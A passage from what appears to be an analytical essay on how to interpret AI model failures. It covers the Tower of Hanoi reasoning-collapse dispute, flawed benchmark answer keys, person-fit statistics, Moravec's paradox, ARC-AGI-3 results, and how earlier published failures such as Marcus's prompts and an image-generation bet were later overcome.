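| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 13 disks, so failing there isn't evidence of bad reasoning. The revised paper leaves out every puzzle with more than 12 disks. But the models collapsed at about eight disks, where the full list of moves takes up only 4% of the token limit. Lawsen accepts this in the corrected version and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since some had written that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first error typically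 came about 40 moves into the 255-move solution. It's hard to explain a wrong move at that point as a decision to save space.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Lawrence Chan of METR asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code tools that chatbots routinely have. The Apple team answered that the models have probably seen such programs in training, and that a maths teacher who asks students to integrate by hand isn't testing whether software can do it.

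The two sides were partly discussing different systems. A model that can't carry out 255 steps by itself may still solve the puzzle when it can run a program. METR's time horizons measure agents with tools, so a model's failure without tools has little bearing on that trend.

The other objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the larger River Crossing puzzles the boat held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across. The original experiment made the serious mistake of including these puzzles and counting every answer to them as a failure. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and the collapse remains. It notes that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in just 11 moves.

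Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then reran parts of the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, ten times each. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat but did worst with five pairs and three seats, so larger puzzles weren't necessarily harder. Apple hadn't tested this model, so its success doesn't show that the models Apple tested would have done better if every puzzle had been solvable.

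For Tower of Hanoi, the same researchers asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini no longer had to write a long list, but it still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided this dispute by using no more than eight disks.

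*LEAD* (2026) later examined the errors of OpenAI's o4-mini. In Tower of Hanoi, the model mostly chose the wrong move, but in Checker Jumping it mostly chose a legal move and then recorded the new position incorrectly, especially when there was a long run of checkers of one colour. The disks are numbered, while checkers of the same colour are written identically. Numbering the checkers might reduce these errors, though the paper leaves that experiment to future work. Part of the Checker Jumping score may therefore reflect trouble copying repeated symbols rather than planning.

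Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that long repetitive tasks go wrong because small errors build up until they cross a threshold. They predict a model's accuracy, *a*, with this formula:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here *c* is the length of the task, *r* is a rate of background noise, and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version. When *q* is 2, the formula becomes

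a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. If accuracy is 99% at one size, this version of the formula predicts 68%, 25% and 7% for the next three sizes. That would look like a sudden collapse on a graph, although the formula includes no particular point at which reasoning stops.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which developed two of the three models.) If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the model still gets the puzzle wrong, but the forecast changes, because lower noise would let a model solve longer puzzles without any new kind of reasoning.

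### Too few attempts and too little computing

The Apple team also tested whether chance explained the collapse. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks with the randomness turned off. With it on, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

If someone gives such a model the eight-disk puzzle five times and the attempts are independent, there is a 37% chance that all five will fail. It would take 15 attempts to reduce the chance that they all fail to 5%. It therefore takes many failed attempts to support the claim that the model can't solve the puzzle, but one or two failures may be enough to suggest that it isn't dependable.

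Models can also fail because they have too little computing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can run the same internal calculation more or fewer times before it answers. In one test, it had to identify what was too big in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars and needing larger jars. The model chose the jars after a few rounds of calculation, but correctly chose the glow sticks after more rounds.

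Researchers call the choice of prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget *elicitation*. Poor elicitation makes a model look worse than it is, but testing with a very large computing budget can also mislead people who will use the model with much less computing power.

### Wrong answer keys

Well-known benchmarks can also mark correct answers wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe the findings. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models were failing. But even if the other 362 problems were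 all sound, about 16% of the full set would be faulty.

Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors might not have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

As models improve, faulty questions cause a larger share of their failures. Suppose again that 5% of the questions on a benchmark are graded so that every answer is marked wrong. If a model gets half of the sound questions wrong, the faulty ones cause about 10% of its failures. If it gets only 1% of the sound questions wrong, they cause 84%. When a strong model misses one of the few questions still unsolved on a benchmark, the answer key is therefore the first thing to check. The same faults can make progress seem to stop, because no model can score above 95%,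 however capable it becomes.

### When the test is not to blame

Blaming the test for a failure is credible if the failure goes away when someone removes the suspected cause. Asking models to solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time removed the suspected cause, but they still failed.

Firestone gives another example of a failure that survived such checks. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than chance. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes were touching. People found the task trivial, so human limitations couldn't explain the gap, and people and machines had the same two answers to choose from. This was good evidence that those networks lacked something people have.

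Test conditions can also produce successes that mean very little. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems, so they might have passed by reproducing a memorized solution. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of the same problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions had leaked into the models' training data.

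Memorised answers raise a benchmark score, while wrong answer keys lower it. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so anyone who rewords the questions a model got wrong should also reword the ones it got right.

A failure matters to someone relying on a system, whatever caused it. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash arrives without the car. They would think to reword the question only if they already suspected that the answer was wrong. Similarly, if a model does better with a shorter prompt, a company benefits only after shortening its own.

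### What a careful failure report contains

A report of a failure is much more useful if it includes the following:

- **The model and date.** The report should give the exact version and settings, because companies change the models behind a product name. Bowman's rule adds how the model compares with the best available and whether someone designed the test to trick it.
- **Repeated samples.** "Failed 12 times out of 15" says much more than one wrong answer, and the count should include every attempt.
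- **Reworded versions.** The tester should write these before seeing any answers, and include some where the right answer changes. If the user only wants to meet a friend at the car wash, walking 50 metres is sensible. A model that still says "drive" may just have learned the answer to the famous question.
- **A fair budget.** The model needs enough output for a complete answer and enough computing time to work it out. If the tester withholds tools, the report should explain why the claim is about the model without them.
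- **A human baseline under the same conditions.** People should get the same wording, choices and help as the model.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) argues that accurate claims about how machines compare with people depend on careful comparisons on the same task. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander tried this informally by giving Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. The child did a little better than the model, but one child can't establish how people in general would do.

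A matching human baseline for Tower of Hanoi would have people write out all 255 moves without touching the disks. Many would probably make a mistake. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus argues that people often fail because they run out of memory, which he considers a poor excuse for a computer's failure. The baseline would show whether the mistake distinguishes machines from people, though the model's answer would still be wrong.

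Wunderlich's car wash test meets much of this standard because he named the models, repeated the runs and included a human baseline. Its main weakness is that he used only one wording.

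## Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones

When a model gets an easy question wrong despite clear wording, a correct answer key and every tool it needs, critics often take the failure as evidence about its successes too. They argue that if a system can't work out that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, it can't really be reasoning when it writes software or proves theorems, so it must have memorised those answers or matched a familiar pattern.

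This argument depends on the unstated premise that anyone or anything able to do a hard task can also do every easier one. That is usually a safe assumption about people. A professional mathematician, for example, can add up a restaurant bill. It is safe for machines only if tasks that are easier for people are also easier for machines.

### Guttman scales and person fit

The social scientist Louis Guttman formalized this premise in the 1940s. On a *Guttman scale*, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier item, so a score of three out of five means the person passed the three easiest.

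Real answers are never that tidy, so test designers use *person-fit statistics* to measure how far someone's results depart from the expected order. The simplest of these counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the person fails the easier one and passes the harder one. Here are two invented test-takers with the same total score:

| Item | Expected chance of passing | Ann | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
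| 1 | 95% | pass | fail |
| 2 | 80% | pass | pass |
| 3 | 50% | pass | fail |
| 4 | 20% | fail | pass |
| 5 | 5% | fail | pass |

Ann has no Guttman errors. Bob has five, out of a maximum of six for anyone with three passes and two failures.

Another statistic also takes account of how surprising each answer is. It starts with

L = Σ [x × log p + (1 − x) × log(1 − p)]

where *x* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *p* is the expected chance of passing. Subtracting the average value of L that these chances predict, and dividing by its standard deviation, gives 0.7 for Ann and −5.4 for Bob. On a test of realistic length, anything below about −2 suggests that a person's total score may be misleading.

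The statistic can't show what went wrong. Bob may have seen the answers to the hard questions in advance, which would make his successes poor evidence of his ability, or he may have been careless on the easy ones, and then his failures should be discounted instead. The critics assume the first explanation, and sometimes they are right, since models have been trained on published test questions.

Bob may also come from a different population than the one used to estimate the expected chances. Spanish toddlers know the word *cuchara* (spoon), but few know *constitución*. An English-speaking adult who has just started learning Spanish may easily guess what *constitución* means and have no idea what *cuchara* means. This reverses the toddlers' order of difficulty, but it is no reason to doubt that the adult really knows what *constitución* means.

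### Moravec's paradox

Some AI researchers have long believed that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. This idea, known as *Moravec's paradox*, is usually traced to *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

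Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode about a billion years of experience, so people don't notice how difficult these tasks are. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and seemed especially difficult only because people had not yet become good at it.

If Moravec was right, we should expect a machine to fail at some tasks that people find easy, even if it is good at ones they find hard. The critics' argument works only if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines have a strong positive correlation, so it fails if the correlation is negative or if there is none.

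Arvind Narayanan attacked the paradox in January 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He says that nobody has ever tested it, and that it seems true because researchers pay attention to only two of the four possible kinds of task:

- Playing football is easy for people and hard for AI. Researchers like such tasks because people prove that they can be done.
- Searching the web is hard for people and easy for AI. Companies invest in such tasks because they make workers more productive.
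- Measuring the brightness of an image and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both. Programmers deal with thousands of tasks like these and nobody writes about them.
- Predicting stock prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both. Researchers make almost no progress on these, so they seldom come up.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 400 tasks are spread evenly over the four cells and researchers notice only 10% of the tasks in the two neglected cells.

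| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 10 noticed | 100 tasks, all noticed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, all noticed | 100 tasks, 10 noticed |

For a two-by-two table, the correlation is the product of the "same" cells minus the product of the "different" cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Over all 400 tasks it is zero. Over the 220 that researchers notice, it is

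(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) = −0.82

If observers notice a share *k* of the neglected tasks, the correlation among the noticed tasks is (k − 1)/(k + 1), so noticing even half of them would produce −0.33. The effect can also hide real agreement between people and machines. With 150 tasks in each of the "same" cells and 50 in each of the others, the true correlation is +0.5, but if observers noticed only a tenth of the neglected tasks, the correlation among the noticed tasks would be −0.54.

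These numbers are invented, so the calculation shows only that selection could have produced the paradox. Narayanan doesn't count any tasks either. It isn't clear that anyone could, because there is no list of all possible tasks to sample from, and people could increase the agreement by adding trivial sums to any list they made. His objection is also much stronger against the popular saying than against what Moravec wrote, which compared a few particular skills.

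Narayanan's point about computer vision is harder to answer. People used to cite vision as a leading example of Moravec's paradox, but they stopped after deep learning made computers much better at recognising objects in about 2012. The evolutionary age of vision was therefore a poor guide to how long computers would struggle with it. Narayanan adds that the main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

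Narayanan's claim that "NP-complete" problems are permanently hard for AI is weaker. The label describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, and ordinary software routinely solves many large practical cases.

Instead of the paradox, he suggests that AI does well in closed domains with fixed rules and immediate feedback, such as chess, and badly in open ones, such as law. A reader replied that formal problems may suit computers because people designed both to leave out real-world complications. This could explain part of Moravec's pattern, but it doesn't defend his evolutionary explanation.

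*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the paradox measurable by breaking it into four quantities that can be estimated for American jobs. One of these is how much people differ in their performance. If evolution has perfected a skill, nearly everyone should be about equally good at it, and according to the paradox, AI will struggle with it. This makes the evolutionary explanation testable in principle, although a study of jobs leaves out unpaid activities.

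### Do people and machines agree about what is hard?

Researchers can measure how closely difficulty for people correlates with difficulty for AI models on a particular set of tasks, though they may not be able to do so for all possible tasks. The most useful study, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), gave people and AI models 100 puzzles of several types, including arithmetic, mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. It measured difficulty for people by how long they took to answer correctly, and difficulty for models by how much reasoning they wrote before giving a valid answer.

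| Correlation in difficulty | Within one type of puzzle | All 100 puzzles together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between people and models | 0.59 to 0.72 | −0.51 to −0.32 |
| Between different models | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

A maze that takes people longer than other mazes also tends to take models longer. Within one type of task, people and models agree on difficulty about as well as two models do. When all the types are pooled, the correlation between people and models turns negative, mainly because arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

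This suggests a better version of the critics' argument. Failing an easy maze is good reason to doubt that a model is good at mazes, even if it has solved a hard one, but very little reason to doubt its success on a hard sum. Similarly, a wrong answer to the car wash question casts doubt on a model's successes with other everyday plans but hardly discredits its software, because the question is at best distantly related to software engineering. An important limit of the study, though, is that it compares the effort behind correct answers and not the failures themselves.

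Other 2026 benchmarks also show agreement within a kind of task. In METR's results, success falls as software tasks take people longer, though not smoothly. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) looked at tasks that agents do by typing commands, and separated a task's depth from the total work it involves. Deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after allowing for the amount of work, with a correlation of −0.49 on one set. The people who wrote that set also tended to rate deeper tasks as harder. Nine of the 11 tasks they called hard had a depth of at least two, compared with eight of the 28 they called easy or medium.

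The agreement is worst on the easiest tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs and sorts the tasks by how long a person would need.

| Time for a person | Share of jobs that were hard for agents |
| --- | --- |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

The order is the same for people and agents, but only 11.1% of the shortest jobs were easy for the agents. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the looking and clicking that even a short job requires. The shares for the shortest jobs are all exact ninths, so that group may contain very few jobs.

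*CogToM* (2026), a set of questions about what other people think, know and perceive, shows a similar pattern. On most types of question, models were right about as often as two human experts agreed. On questions about perception, the experts always agreed, but the models' average accuracy was below 30%. *CogToM* calls this Moravec's paradox. However, agreement between two experts shows that a question is clear, and a clear question isn't necessarily easy.

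Errors on easy tasks aren't new. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the language models of the time did worse on questions that people found harder, but weren't reliable even on the easiest ones. Those models are now several generations old. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave AI models six tests made for children. Which tests were hard tended to match more closely between people and the larger and better models, but no model matched people as closely as two random groups of people matched each other. Models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at working out how a shape would look when turned. Within each test, the match was mostly weak. For example, children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions.

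*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on abstract visual puzzles, describes research that found no correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI. It also argues, as critics do, that passing hard tasks while failing easy ones indicates reliance on surface features. But if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, models will often pass tasks that people find hard and fail tasks that people find easy, whatever the models rely on. The survey's example was that language models scored above 90% on many parts of a well-known exam but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. By July, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

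People also fail some easy tasks while passing harder ones. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares the task length at which the success rate is 80% with the length at which it is 50%. For models since GPT-4, the 80% length is about a fifth of the 50% length. For the people who did METR's tasks, it is about a twenty-fifth. Their 50% length was about 90 minutes, so their 80% length was under four minutes. They failed surprisingly short tasks, but they also finished more of the very long ones than a model with the same 50% length would.

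Mineault and colleagues take the human curve as evidence that people recover from their mistakes during long tasks. They may be right, but the curve is based on only two numbers and pools different people. An expert who passes everything and a novice who fails everything together produce a flat curve, even if each of them follows a perfect Guttman scale.

### Where the unevenness comes from

Training data may explain why tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Mineault and colleagues argue that models learn from what people write and do, which leaves out much of the thinking behind it. The abilities they list as missing include monitoring one's own work, changing strategy, learning throughout life and understanding other people.

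In their main example, a small programming job, the researchers asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess problems in which White mates in one move. They ran the request ten times with each model. The models could write a working board with draggable pieces, which a beginner would find difficult, but they usually produced chess positions that were illegal or had no solution. When the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeated feedback, it kept writing positions by hand, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them.

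They also looked at the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to launch GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that hardly any test the missing abilities. This finding is partly circular, because their list of abilities comes from an earlier survey whose bottom tier is defined as what AI research has "rarely explored", and AI benchmarks are unlikely to cover that tier thoroughly. They propose training models on data about how people think, including recordings of brain activity. This remedy is untested, and they suggest about 500 hours of data as a first trial.

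*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise name for the problem. It argues that models can reason well wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and can train on answers that a computer can check, while people can reason about something new without either. This is close to Narayanan's distinction between open and closed domains. Both accounts imply that the easy tasks models fail will mostly be those nobody has found a way to mark automatically.

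The trouble with all these explanations is that nobody knows exactly what a large model has learned. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using very small networks and a game whose correct answers are all known. On each turn, the network sees four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A total of 24 or more turns a hidden switch on, a total of 12 or less turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the probabilities of a low, middle or high total on the next turn, which are (½, ¼, ¼) when the switch is off and (¼, ¼, ½) when it is on.

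The networks' average error was more than 30 times smaller than the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But on some specially constructed sequences, their probabilities were wrong by about 0.25. This is the difference between the two correct answers, so in the worst cases a network was predicting as if the switch were in the opposite position.

Many of the mistakes involved totals close to 12 or 24. A person adding up the weights would find a total of 12 no harder than a total of 8. But the networks had learned only to approximate the one sum that their predictions required, not to add in general. Tsiokos could read that sum, the first slot's total, from a network's internal state with 97% to 98% accuracy, and the other slots' totals with only 5% to 10%. Supplying the exact totals removed most but not all of the errors.

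Gans's bridge model had already shown in theory how a good average can coexist with bad local errors, and these networks behave that way in practice. The result partly supports the critics, because the odd failures revealed that the networks lacked a skill their scores seemed to imply. But their predictions were still right nearly all the time, so the successes were real. Tsiokos leaves open whether the same explanation holds for large models.

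### ARC-AGI-3

Single questions like the car wash one are a weak basis for any of these arguments. ARC-AGI-3 is a much stronger one, because it is a class of tasks that people could do and the best models at first could not. It consists of 135 small video games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games.

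The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that 458 members of the public took part, with one attempt at each game they saw. For the 25 public games, it lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Some ordinary people can do these tasks without training, but many of them are not easy in the way that the car wash question is.

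The scores are not percentages of games solved either. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original formula for each level:

score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took ten gets 1%. The human used for comparison was originally the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later switched to the median player, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

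With those cautions, this is how the best scores have moved in 2026 under ARC Prize's own testing conditions:

| Reported | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The paper's April revision reported a score of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the March models. METR then estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. In July, Alberto was still asking, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, how a model that worked on famous mathematical problems could fail nine out of ten games that he and his readers would beat fairly easily. He also pointed out that the model's score was nearly 20 times that of the previous OpenAI model, and that on the current trend the benchmark would be finished by the end of the year.

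Part of the weakness came from the test conditions. ARC Prize's software was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and weren't made for this benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had finished it.

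GPT-6 Astra shows the same difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Lost notes can't explain everything, because scores also rose from model to model under ARC Prize's own conditions. ARC Prize attributes the rise to better reasoning. Training on similar puzzles could also explain it, since Opus 5 came out after the format was public. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who runs that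 test, thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though he can't tell what Anthropic used.

So the critics were right in March that leading models were failing at something quite general that a dozen random members of the public could manage between them. But they would have been wrong to conclude that the same models' programming ability was an illusion, and the gap wasn't evidence that progress had slowed. ARC-AGI-3 is also awkward for Mineault and colleagues, who in August cited the ARC puzzles as evidence that models lack cognitive flexibility. A month later, a model had proved more efficient at them than most people. OpenAI hasn't published its training data, but nothing suggests that it needed brain recordings to train the model.

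### What one average can hide

Unevenness does undermine the conclusion that a model's average score measures its general ability. A single score can be fairly informative about a person because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. An employer who learns that an applicant has a mathematics degree can assume that the applicant can also read a calendar and order a pizza. The puzzle results show that this assumption is unsafe for a model, even one that performs well above the average mathematician.

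Supporters of a single scale reply that benchmark scores rise and fall together, which lets Epoch AI combine them into one index. But a comparison of models from different years would show this even if the abilities were unrelated. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because both increase with age. To test whether one ability predicts another, we need to compare models of about the same date and cost.

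An average also depends on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose model A scores 90% on mathematics and 50% on errands, while model B scores 75% and 70%.

| Weight on mathematics | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 82% | 74% |
| 20% | 58% | 71% |

Neither model is better in general. The first set of weights would suit a research institute, and the second someone who wants an assistant.

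The choice of weights affects the trend less than the ranking. If a later model gets 95% on mathematics and 75% on errands, it beats both A and B under any weights. But the measured speed of progress does depend on the weights. The later model improves on B by 20 points in mathematics and only five in errands, so with the weights in the table, an index made mostly of mathematics would rise by 17 points and one made mostly of errands by eight. METR's horizons are also far shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software, so someone who reads its main graph as a measure of what AI can do in an office will badly overestimate what it can do there. One weak skill can also keep a model from completing an entire job, however good it is at the rest.

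## What happened to published failures, and the charge of moving the goalposts

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7%. Many older published failures have also disappeared, though usually over years. Sceptics have often responded by pointing to new failures, and their opponents then accuse them of *moving the goalposts*, which means changing a standard after someone has met or missed it. Optimists face the same charge when they replace a failed forecast with one for a later date.

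### Reading tests, 2017 to 2019

Jia and Liang's 2017 attack on reading-comprehension systems is an early case with good measurements. Their program added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't change the answer. One passage was about John Elway, who played quarterback in a Super Bowl at age 38. When the program added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a "Champ Bowl", a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

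Bowman collected later results on the same questions. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The harder version of the attack added the most confusing of several sentences, while the easier version added a sentence at random.

| System | Year | Original questions | Harder attack | Easier attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
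| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder attack, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. The distracting sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. The weakness was much smaller but still real, so someone citing the 2017 result in 2019 was exaggerating it.

### Marcus's prompts, 2020 to 2023

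Marcus's January 2020 prompts for GPT-2 included simple counting. Given four plates with one cookie on each, the model gave a total of 24. It completed a sentence about a broken water bottle with a few drops of beer being left. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches to AI.

In June 2022, Alexander gave nine of these prompts, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten, he marked five of its answers clearly right, two clearly wrong and two debatable. It correctly counted four cookies, and gave Greek as the language of people from Mykonos and German as the language of people from Hamburg. But in its answer about the broken water bottle, a third of a litre was still inside.

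Marcus and Davis had published a second list in August 2020, this time about the original GPT-3. In one example, a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Alexander retested six of these prompts on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of six. In the newer version's continuations, the drinker survived, and an oversized dining table fit through a doorway after its legs were removed. The original GPT-3's solution had been to saw the door in half. Alexander gave half a mark for a prompt about a lawyer whose trousers are stained but whose bathing suit is clean. In the newer version's answer, the lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court, but with a warning that this wouldn't normally be appropriate.

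Alexander wrote that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two". His own scoring doesn't quite support this, since GPT-3 still got two of the nine clearly wrong nearly two and a half years after the first list. He also retested only failures, so he couldn't detect answers that had got worse, as Davis objected.

In 2023 another user gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts, asked for answers of no more than 50 words, and judged every answer correct. By then the prompts had been online for years, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. One reader reworded a couple of them and found GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the published discussions contained mostly wrong answers, which wouldn't obviously have helped a model learn the right ones. All 15 failures had disappeared within about three years, but only a few informal tests suggested that GPT-4 could handle new questions of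 the same kind.

Some failures had already disappeared in newer models before anyone published them. In early 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of the American states with their populations and incomes, and it left out several states. He had used the free version, which ran on a model from May 2024. When a subscriber gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling, it listed all 50.

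### The bet on image generation

In his 2022 retest, Alexander was partly defending a bet about AI-generated pictures. DALL-E 2 often drew everything a prompt mentioned but combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought such errors showed that the system had no internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", meaning solving it would be as hard as building an AI with general human ability.

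Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms they agreed. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would draw ten pictures for each of these prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
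- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Robots could replace people in the pictures, because some generators refused to draw humans. A writer known as Gwern would settle any dispute.

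| Date | Generator | Prompts right | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same pictures | 1 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

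In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. Readers protested, and Surge offered to have its staff grade the pictures. The staff accepted only the cat, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited for the agreed date.

The rule didn't require a generator to be reliable. Suppose each picture has an independent chance *q* of being right. The chance of at least one correct picture in ten is 1 − (1 − q)^10, which is one half when *q* is 6.7%. A generator that got one picture in 15 right would therefore have had an even chance of winning on at least three of the five prompts.

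GPT-4o easily exceeded that standard by getting all five pictures right on the first try. A generator with a 6.7% success rate would get all five right about once in 740,000 attempts. Alexander later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier pictures, since those generators had gotten some details right by coincidence.

The result settled the bet but not the whole disagreement. GPT-4o lacked general human ability, so either Vitor was wrong to call the problem AI-complete, or drawing five scenes was too easy a test of whether it had been solved. Vitor lost fairly either way, because he had accepted the test in advance.

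### Failures that lasted or came back

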